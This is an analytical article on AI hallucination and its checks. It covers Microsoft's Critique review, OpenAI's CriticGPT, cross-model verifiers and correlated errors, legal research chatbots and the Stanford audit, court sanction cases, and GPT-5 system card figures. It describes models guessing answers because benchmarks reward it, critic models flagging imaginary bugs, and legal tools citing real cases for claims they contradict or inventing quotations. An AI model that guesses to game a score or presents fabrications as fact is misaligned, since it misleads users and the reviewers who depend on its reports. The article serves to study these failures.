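Microsoft reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, a relative gain of 13.88%. GPT-5.2, the judge Microsoft used, had given Perplexity's system 50.4 in the DRACO paper, so Researcher with Critique scored 57.4. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the true lead could plausibly be between about 3 and 11 points.

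GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the paper's three judges. Gemini-3-Pro gave the same Perplexity system 70.5, and a 7-point lead over that score would be a gain of only 10%. All three judges ranked the top four systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentage. The benchmark may also be slightly harder for Perplexity than for its rivals, because the experts revised any task on which Perplexity's system scored above 90%, which was about 45% of the tasks.

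The lead over Perplexity doesn't measure the effect of the review, because the two products also use different search tools and models. Microsoft's comparison of Researcher with and without Critique is more useful. It found these gains:

| Part of the DRACO score | Gain from adding Critique |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | +3.33 |
| Presentation quality | +3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | +2.58 |

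Citation quality also improved significantly, though apparently by less than factual accuracy did. If these gains are in points, the review can't have raised the total by much more than 3.3. So more than half of the 7-point lead over Perplexity probably came from Researcher itself, before Claude's review.

Even the gain in factual accuracy is weak evidence that Claude removes fabrications. DRACO has about 20 factual criteria per task, and nearly all of them reward the report for stating a particular fact correctly. On average, only 0.4 per task penalize a factual error. A report that invents a Siemens contract loses nothing unless one of these negative criteria covers it. If Claude leaves the invented contract in place and adds two real ones that the draft missed, the factual score goes up.

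A gain of 2.58 points is also small in practical terms. If the factual criteria have equal weight, Claude's review adds or corrects about one expected fact in every two reports. The gains were not statistically significant in two of the ten subject areas, academic research and searches for obscure facts, where invented sources and details would be a particular concern. Microsoft attributes the lack of significance to high variance.

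A direct test would have people find the fabrications in a set of GPT's drafts and count how many remained after Claude's review. It would measure how often GPT fabricates and what share of the fabrications Claude catches. Microsoft has the drafts and the revised reports, but its announcement gives neither number.

### A critic that found real and imaginary bugs

OpenAI had tested a similar critic two years earlier. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT was meant to help the people who grade answers for training, so it commented on the code without changing it.

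In one example, a user wanted a program that opens files only from the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT flagged this check because someone could get around it by giving another folder a name that starts the same way, such as "/safedir2".

To train CriticGPT, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and then ranked critiques of it. The trained model caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

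But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and raised trivial complaints, much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that these problems were hard to separate from its strengths, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. They had the critic write several critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

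predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticized

With a larger bonus, the model catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones. The researchers didn't know which setting was best for training, and developers of a product that reviews drafts have to make the same choice.

OpenAI researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer and the critique, and agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Second contractors who saw no critique found a serious problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic helped find errors that people had missed, but the two figures cover different sets of answers, since the 24% includes only those CriticGPT had flagged. In the other 76% of flagged answers, the contractor didn't confirm a serious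 problem.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT often rejected its comments. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. In Microsoft's product, nobody reviews Claude's objections before they affect the report.

### Why Microsoft might want another company's model

Having GPT review its own draft would be cheaper. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. It recommended checking their answers against sources such as search results, a calculator or the output of a program. Claude's review comes from outside GPT, but it isn't evidence about whether Siemens won a contract.

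A second model can still help if it makes different mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. After accounting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the study found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

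Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 open models on nine sets of questions. They measured the benefit of a checker as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. However, the gains were consistently large only on math and logic problems, where a checker can work through the steps again. Reasoning alone isn't enough to check whether a contract exists.

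The second model also has to be capable enough to find the first model's errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions to difficult math problems. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, labeled nearly everything correct and couldn't find errors in the stronger models' work. That Claude model is from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the one in Critique, but it shows that a checker from another company can be worse than no checker if it approves whatever it reads.

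### How shared errors lower a critic's recall

The case for a different company's model depends on how often two companies' models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). One leaderboard they used covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%.

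Their figures make it possible to estimate how much this hurts a critic. For an average pair of models from different companies, the regressions give three numbers:

- The models agree on 69% of all questions.
- When at least one is wrong, they agree 24% of the time.
- When both are wrong, they agree 60% of the time.

Let w be the share of questions that at least one model gets wrong. Both models are right on 1 − w of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.24w. They agree on 0.69 of the questions in total, so w is about 0.41, and they give the same wrong answer on about 9.8% of all questions. These make up 60% of the questions both models get wrong, so both are wrong on about 16.3% of all questions. If the two models are equally accurate, each is wrong on about 28.6%.

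Suppose one model writes the answers, and a second model answers the same questions and objects whenever it disagrees. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where they are as correlated as Kim and colleagues found.

| Per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the draft | 286 | 286 |
| Critic also wrong | 82 | 163 |
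| Critic gives the same wrong answer | 27 | 98 |
| Wrong answers caught (recall) | 259 (91%) | 188 (66%) |
| Correct answers challenged (false alarms) | 204 (29%) | 123 (17%) |

Shared errors reduce recall from 91% to 66%. They also reduce false alarms, because the critic is more often right when the first model is. In 65 of the 188 cases, the critic catches the error but has a different wrong answer, so a critic that rewrites the draft would replace one error with another.

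The same calculation for two different models from the same company gives a recall of about 63%, only 3 points lower. A model that checks its own answers could do much worse, since it may give the same answer again.

The models' accuracy affects recall more than whether they come from the same company. When two models from different companies are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, recall falls to about 55%, compared with 95% if their errors were independent. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but they share a larger proportion of them. These estimates are all rough because they combine averages over many pairs of models.

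These figures also don't estimate Claude's recall in Critique. Two models can easily choose the same wrong option out of four, but they are unlikely to invent the same Siemens contract independently. The calculation is a better guide to popular misconceptions, which both models may have learned from the same web pages. With an invented contract, the danger is that Claude rates it as plausible as GPT did and so does not look it up.

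Correlated errors could also affect the DRACO result. Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades others against its own answers overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company. OpenAI made both the model that drafts Researcher's reports and the judge that scored them. DRACO's judge compares reports with criteria written by experts, which should reduce this problem, but Microsoft published results from only one judge.

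*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the two companies' models with the roles reversed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted 150 errors in them. In the main comparison, a new Claude session found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 of the 150, or 57%.

If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 29 of the 94 that Claude missed, or 31%. Part of that drop may be because some errors are hard for any reviewer to find, but 31% is the more relevant figure for a product that adds a second model to catch what the first one misses.

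Two Claude reviews together found only 64 errors, so adding the second company's model did help. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because many of its reviews were in English and the program that counted the matches looked for Korean keywords.

The experiment also found a kind of false alarm that could make a filter delete true statements. Song attributed 187 of the false alarms from the OpenAI and Google reviewers to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool connected with Claude didn't exist. The counts are approximate because Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and didn't check the results by hand. A reviewer that relies on memory instead of searching the web may delete a mention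 of an unfamiliar product as a fabrication.

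## Legal research tools that link every citation: Lexis and Westlaw

A model that reviews a draft from memory can mistake something real for something invented. A legal publisher can do better by looking up every cited case in its own database. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both launched chatbots for lawyers in late 2023 and assured customers that these had largely solved the problem that produced the fake case *Varghese*.

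### How a citation becomes a link

Suppose a lawyer asks what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. The product finds the case in the publisher's database and gives the record to a language model along with the question. The model writes the answer, and the software links the citation to the publisher's copy of the opinion. A link needs a document to point to, so linking also checks that the cited case exists.

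Neither company publishes enough detail to show how much the search contributes and how much the check does. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, suspect that Westlaw's chatbot adds citations after the model has written the text. If so, the statement may not have come from the cited case, as with the citations RARR adds.

The lookup also depends on what the database contains. Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his sanctions order in June 2023. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both imported its full text at first and linked the citations inside it. Within days they replaced the text with an image. Both now put a warning on decisions that discuss fake authorities and try to leave the fake citations unlinked, but they have occasionally linked an invented case name to the real case at the same citation,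 which is how *Holliday* could pass a lookup.

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that giving the model retrieved documents "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, promised that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts".

The companies didn't agree on what a hallucination is. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis promises only that the link leads to a real document, even if that document contradicts the answer.

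### How the Stanford audit graded answers

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these promises in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions the products were known to get wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

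The researchers graded every answer by hand. They illustrate the grades with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Obergefell v. Hodges*:

| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| Refusal to answer | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Hallucinated (misgrounded) |
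| No | Hallucinated (incorrect) |

A fourth grader, who hadn't seen the first three graders' decisions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with them 85.4% of the time.

The fourth row of results below leaves out incomplete answers and comes from the rates above it.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
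| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |
| Average length in words, leaving out refusals | 219 | 350 | 175 |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 hallucinated 43% of the time when it answered the same questions without access to outside sources.

Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, searches articles by the company's own lawyers instead of court decisions. Its hallucination rate was the same as that of Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a usable answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or cited sources that didn't support them.

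Westlaw's answers were longer, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI had kept its error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, about 26% of them would have contained an error. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two products.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and don't claim that lawyers would see error rates of 17% or 33% in everyday use. But the tools also made errors on the general questions, including those from bar exam practice.

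### Which Thomson Reuters product to test

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong tool. It explained in *AI on Trial* that it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions that Practical Law's articles didn't cover, including many of those in the study. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" promise the study had quoted against the company was about AI-Assisted Research.

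The researchers had asked for access to that product three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused each time. Thomson Reuters says it granted access in the days before publication, when it was offered an advance copy of the study, but Magesh and colleagues say they got access after the first version came out.

The researchers ran the questions on AI-Assisted Research in late May. It gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, so the company was right that the tool suited the questions better. But it also hallucinated twice as often, which contradicted the promise of "nearly zero" hallucinations much more than the original result had.

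Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied that internal testing had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). Customers may well ask easier questions than those in the audit. A looser definition of accuracy could also explain part of the difference, but Westlaw would reach only 67% in the audit even if every incomplete answer counted as accurate. Outsiders can't tell what explains the rest without the company's questions and grading rules.

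LexisNexis promoted the first version of the study as a win over its rival. It also released a second generation of its product, which the study doesn't cover, and repeated that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

### A real case that held the opposite

In one of its hallucinated answers, Westlaw's chatbot stated that when a lender takes the collateral for a loan obtained by fraud, this counts as a return of "any part" of the loan money. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as establishing this. The case is real, but the Court held the opposite. The lender lost money, so taking the collateral doesn't return any part of what it lost.

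The difference affects how much the offender owes. Suppose he borrows $200,000 against a house, and the bank takes the house when it is worth $150,000 but later sells it for $120,000. Under the chatbot's rule, he owes $50,000. Under *Robers*, only the money from the sale counts, so he owes $80,000.

A filter could run several checks on this citation without catching the mistake:

1. A lookup of 572 U.S. 639 finds a case.
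2. The name in the database matches the name in the answer.
3. The link opens the Supreme Court's opinion.
4. A search of the opinion finds the quoted words "any part".

Only a support check can catch a citation to a real case that doesn't back the claim, and court opinions make that check difficult. Judges usually describe the arguments they reject, so an opinion can contain a passage that seems to support the wrong answer. For example, Westlaw's chatbot claimed that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected it.

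Even a check that a cited case is still good law can miss an error. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI told the researchers to apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws. That standard comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Instead of *Casey*, the answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a decision that describes *Casey* and has not been overturned. Shepard's, the Lexis service that tracks whether later courts have rejected a case, marked *Reynolds* with a positive symbol.

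Westlaw's equivalent of Shepard's may have made some errors harder to notice. It puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. In several answers, the chatbot stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removes citations to red-flagged cases but keeps the sentences they supported, which would leave the lawyer with an outdated rule and no flagged citation to warn them.

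The researchers also compared each answer with the list of documents the product had retrieved. Errors can have several causes. Misreading or faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28% of Lexis's, while poor search results contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of Lexis's. Better search would therefore probably help Lexis more than Westlaw, whose chatbot often misread relevant documents it had retrieved.

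### Did the errors shift, or were these the ones left over?

Magesh and colleagues describe 20 hallucinated answers from the three products in detail. None cites a nonexistent case, and most misstate or misapply a real authority. The researchers chose these examples, so the examples may not be typical. The researchers also mention another report, of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025 when it was still 2024. Still, the errors in the 20 answers are very different from those in Schwartz's filing, and the difference could have arisen in two ways.

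Suppose a model without any checks writes 100 answers, of which 30 cite an invented case and 15 have a misgrounded citation. If the product deletes the invented cases, misgrounded citations go from a third of the errors to all of them, but their number stays at 15. If the product instead makes the model replace each invented case with a real one, and 10 of the replacements don't support the claim, the lawyer gets 25 misgrounded citations. The filter has then turned 10 invented cases into errors that are harder to spot.

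The audit can't show which of these happened, because its single hallucination rate for each product combines invented cases with misgrounded citations. The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't help much, because GPT-4 had no search and the researchers told it not to hedge. Either difference could explain its higher rate as much as the missing lookup could. The audit shows that misgrounded citations remained, but not that the products created more of them.

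One answer does look like a replacement. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge, probably because the search matched the name "Luther". A chatbot without a database might have invented an opinion instead. If this happens often, searching a database before writing could produce misgrounded citations even without a later check.

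LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters could settle the question by running the same model on the same questions with the search and the lookup each switched on and off, and counting the two kinds of error separately. This would also show how often the model invents cases on its own, which the audit doesn't measure for either company.

### What changed after 2024

LexisNexis released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the audit's percentages apply to neither product. Lawyers and librarians still quote them. Thomson Reuters has become more cautious, and in January 2026 it subtitled a report for courts "Minimizing and managing hallucinations and ensuring veracity".

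The newer products can leave errors in a brief. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer, used CoCounsel to prepare two appeal briefs in *United States v. Farris*. The briefs cited real authorities but contained "false quotations and misleading legal arguments", and the Sixth Circuit removed him from the case in April 2026. Howe explained that he was new to the program and hadn't used it this way for an appeal before. He had left the checking to his staff.

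One lawyer's briefs can't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes. But Thomson Reuters has the full text of court opinions, so its software could in principle compare every quotation with its source before a lawyer sees the draft.

Errors can also enter after that point. Lawyers at a Maryland firm told a federal judge that they had researched their cases in Westlaw and then edited the briefs with a different AI tool, which corrupted the quotations. A check inside the research product can't catch this, which is a reason to check the finished document as well.

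### Checking quotations and holdings: *Fletcher v. Experian*

Several companies now sell checkers for finished briefs. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* describes three. CiteSentinel flags cases and statutes that may not exist, and its makers are developing a test of whether a case supports the claim it is cited for. CiteCheck AI, which is unrelated to the CiteCheck for scientific references, tests whether a case exists and matches its citation. Clearbrief shows the source next to the lawyer's sentence.

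BriefCatch, a company that sells editing software to law firms and courts, launched a more ambitious checker, RealityCheck, in March 2026. It first looks up each case and federal statute and compares the citation's details with the record. AI models then judge whether the quoted words appear in the opinion and whether the case supports the claim. Ordinary text search could do most of the quotation checking, as long as it allows for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to shorten quotations. Judging whether a case supports a claim is much harder, as GPT-5's results in Liu and colleagues' test showed.

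A brief in *Fletcher v. Experian* shows why these extra checks are needed. Robert Fletcher sued over a car loan account that someone else had opened in his name, and the trial court fined his lawyer for failing to investigate the claims. On appeal, another lawyer at the firm, Heather Hersh, filed a reply brief that made the judges suspicious. They sent her a list of 21 problems. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, reproduces the list, which breaks down as follows:

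| Problem | Number | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 0 | Look up the citation |
| Quotation that isn't in the cited case | 15 | Search the opinion for the words |
| Case that doesn't support the claim | 4 | Compare the claim with the opinion |
| False statement about the lawsuit itself | 2 | Read the other side's brief and the court record |

A tool that only tests whether cases exist would have passed every item on the list. For example, the brief claimed that the Fifth Circuit had reversed a fine in *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, but the court had upheld the fine. A checker that reads only court opinions would also miss the last two problems, which were an invented quotation from the opposing side's brief and a claim that the opposing side had never served a formal motion for sanctions.

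Quotation checks and support checks catch different errors. The brief attributed several invented quotations to *Fox v. Vice*, including one that limits a defendant to the fees "that would not have been incurred but for the frivolous claim". *Fox* does set that limit, so a support check might accept the sentence even though the quotation is fake. A quotation check might accept the *Robers* citation because the quoted words are real, even though the claim is wrong.

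BriefCatch says its RealityCheck tool found all 19 errors about legal authorities on the court's list, plus seven more. The company announced this three weeks after the court published the list. Even if the claim is accurate, a tool that catches only 85% of such errors would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 19, and a better chance if errors in the same brief tend to be equally easy to catch. The announcement doesn't list the seven extra errors, so readers can't tell whether any are false alarms.

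Which program produced the errors is unclear. Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and later admitted using AI but said it only organized her arguments. The court didn't believe her. It concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief, and fined her $2,500. Two of the sources she named, Casetext and vLex, are AI products, but the court didn't establish that either wrote the false quotations.

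Chief Judge Elrod also observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", which fits both *Fletcher* and *Farris*. But this is her impression of the filings that reach courts, and lawyers may be catching more of the invented cases before they file.

### What a count of court decisions can measure

Many discussions of this problem, including Elrod's opinion, cite *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 entries by May 17, 2026. By October 10 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor.

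That is an increase of about five cases a day. BriefCatch had put the total at "more than 1,000" on March 10. If it was only slightly above 1,000, the database grew by almost seven cases a day that spring and has slowed since. Better research tools and checkers may have contributed to such a slowdown, but courts may also have stopped writing about every incident, or Charlotin may not yet have found the most recent decisions.

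The count can't show whether models fabricate less, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. If lawyers used AI for four times as many filings and the share with fabrications fell by half, the count would still double. The count also depends on who uses AI. About 60% of the US cases involve people without a lawyer, who may use different tools and be less likely to notice an invented case.

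The database also includes only errors that someone caught and a judge wrote about. It is easy to show that a case doesn't exist, but a misstated holding may go unnoticed unless someone reads the opinion. If chatbots replaced every invented case with a real one that didn't support the claim, the count could fall even though just as many errors reached the courts.

The number of known US cases varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Each decision counts once, however many errors it involves. The entry for Schwartz's case lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases, but adds only one to the total.

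## Measuring the model without help: OpenAI's GPT-5 series

A developer can measure how often its model fabricates by giving it a fixed set of questions and checking the answers. Court decisions can't show this rate. OpenAI publishes such results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany its models. Many of the results are for a model that can search the web, since ChatGPT has browsing on by default. Measuring how prone the model itself is to fabricate requires results without browsing.

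### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

The paper traces such answers to two stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, sorting an equal mix of true and false statements into the right piles. They prove that, roughly,

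share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

The bound is useful when false answers far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays (364 wrong dates for each right one), and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

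Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a model taking a 100-question test knows 60 of the answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per error |
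|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Abstain when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Without a penalty, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A guess with probability q of being right then has an expected score of

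q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if q is greater than t. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9.

Two OpenAI models show the same trade-off on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

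Even when a model can browse, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. A post-generation filter can delete the guess, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess.

### GPT-5 with and without browsing

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse, and a grader model with web access extracted the claims from each answer and looked for errors. The results come from a chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

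| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The first two models reason step by step before answering, and gpt-5-thinking replaced o3. On these figures, o3's average answer contained about 1.1 incorrect claims and gpt-5-thinking's about 0.3. The average number of correct claims fell by only half a claim, so gpt-5-thinking didn't get its lower error rate just by saying less.

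The exact percentages are less certain. When people checked the grader's claims themselves, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI found that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to spot more real errors than the people did. Still, 25% disagreement is high for measuring an error rate of 4.5%. The ratio between two models' error rates is more reliable, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on both.

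OpenAI doesn't report these prompts without browsing, but it ran another test both ways. It took questions about broad concepts and about specific people, places and things from LongFact, a public benchmark, and requests for biographies from FActScore. The shares of incorrect claims come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and its companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*:

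| | gpt-5-thinking, browsing | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | o3, browsing | o3, no browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| People, places and things | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 24.2% |

o3 seems about equally reliable on all three kinds of question with browsing on, but with browsing off, its error rate on biographies is four times its rate on concepts. A developer who tested o3 only with browsing on would miss this weakness, and users would run into it whenever a search failed. gpt-5-thinking has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

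The comparison also suggests that gpt-5-thinking's advantage doesn't come only from better searching, because it made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in both conditions. The size of the gap is less certain because o3 graded the answers, including its own. If it undercounted its own errors, the real gap is larger.

On SimpleQA, again without web access, the advantage nearly disappears. gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. So when they couldn't answer correctly, o3 almost always guessed, and gpt-5-thinking guessed about 89% of the time. The question format probably matters, because a model can leave an uncertain date out of a long answer but has to guess or abstain when the date is the whole answer.

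GPT-5 also struggles with requests for citations when it can't search. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes a researcher, Asai, who found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues measured a similar rate, 42.5%, when they asked GPT-5 for computer science papers without search. OpenAI's 1.4% and Asai's 39% both describe GPT-5 without browsing, so a "closed-book hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

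### Did GPT-5.1 get better or worse?

Later cards raise the possibility that browsing can reverse the order of two versions. OpenAI repeated its test on ChatGPT-like prompts for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites Mashable's account of OpenAI's documents, gives average hallucination rates for the thinking models and adds that GPT-5.2's rate falls with browsing on. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives a lower set of rates, for answers with at least one major error:

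| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates in *GPT‑5.2* | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| Rates in Aigazine | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

If both rows measure the same thing, the first without browsing and the second with it, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with it. Both accounts are second-hand, so this is only a possible case of one measure improving while the other gets worse.

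Aigazine's numbers also conflict with those in the first card, although the model is nominally the same. Aigazine reports that 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% in August, and that 7.3% of its answers had a major error, compared with 4.8%. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error. Whatever the reason, rates from different cards can't be used to show a trend.

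### GPT-5.5 and the 86% hallucination rate

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged because an earlier model made a factual error. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

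If "23% more likely to be correct" means that the error rate per claim fell by 23%, the two results are consistent if GPT-5.5 makes about a quarter more claims. Each answer would then contain almost as many errors as before, but more correct statements. The choice of prompts may also exaggerate the improvement. If GPT-5.4 made some of the flagged errors, the test questions were partly selected for its failures. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the models could browse the web.

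The closed-book results look very different. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. One asks which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. The model has no tools, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grader model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The hallucination rate is

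hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, so it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong across all questions.

Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. On its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly. Since it failed to answer 43% correctly, its hallucination rate was 37/43, or about 86%.

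| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose even though the share of wrong answers fell by a quarter. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to a slightly larger share of the rest. The rest were fewer and probably harder than for GPT-5, so the two hallucination rates are based on different sets of questions. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings.

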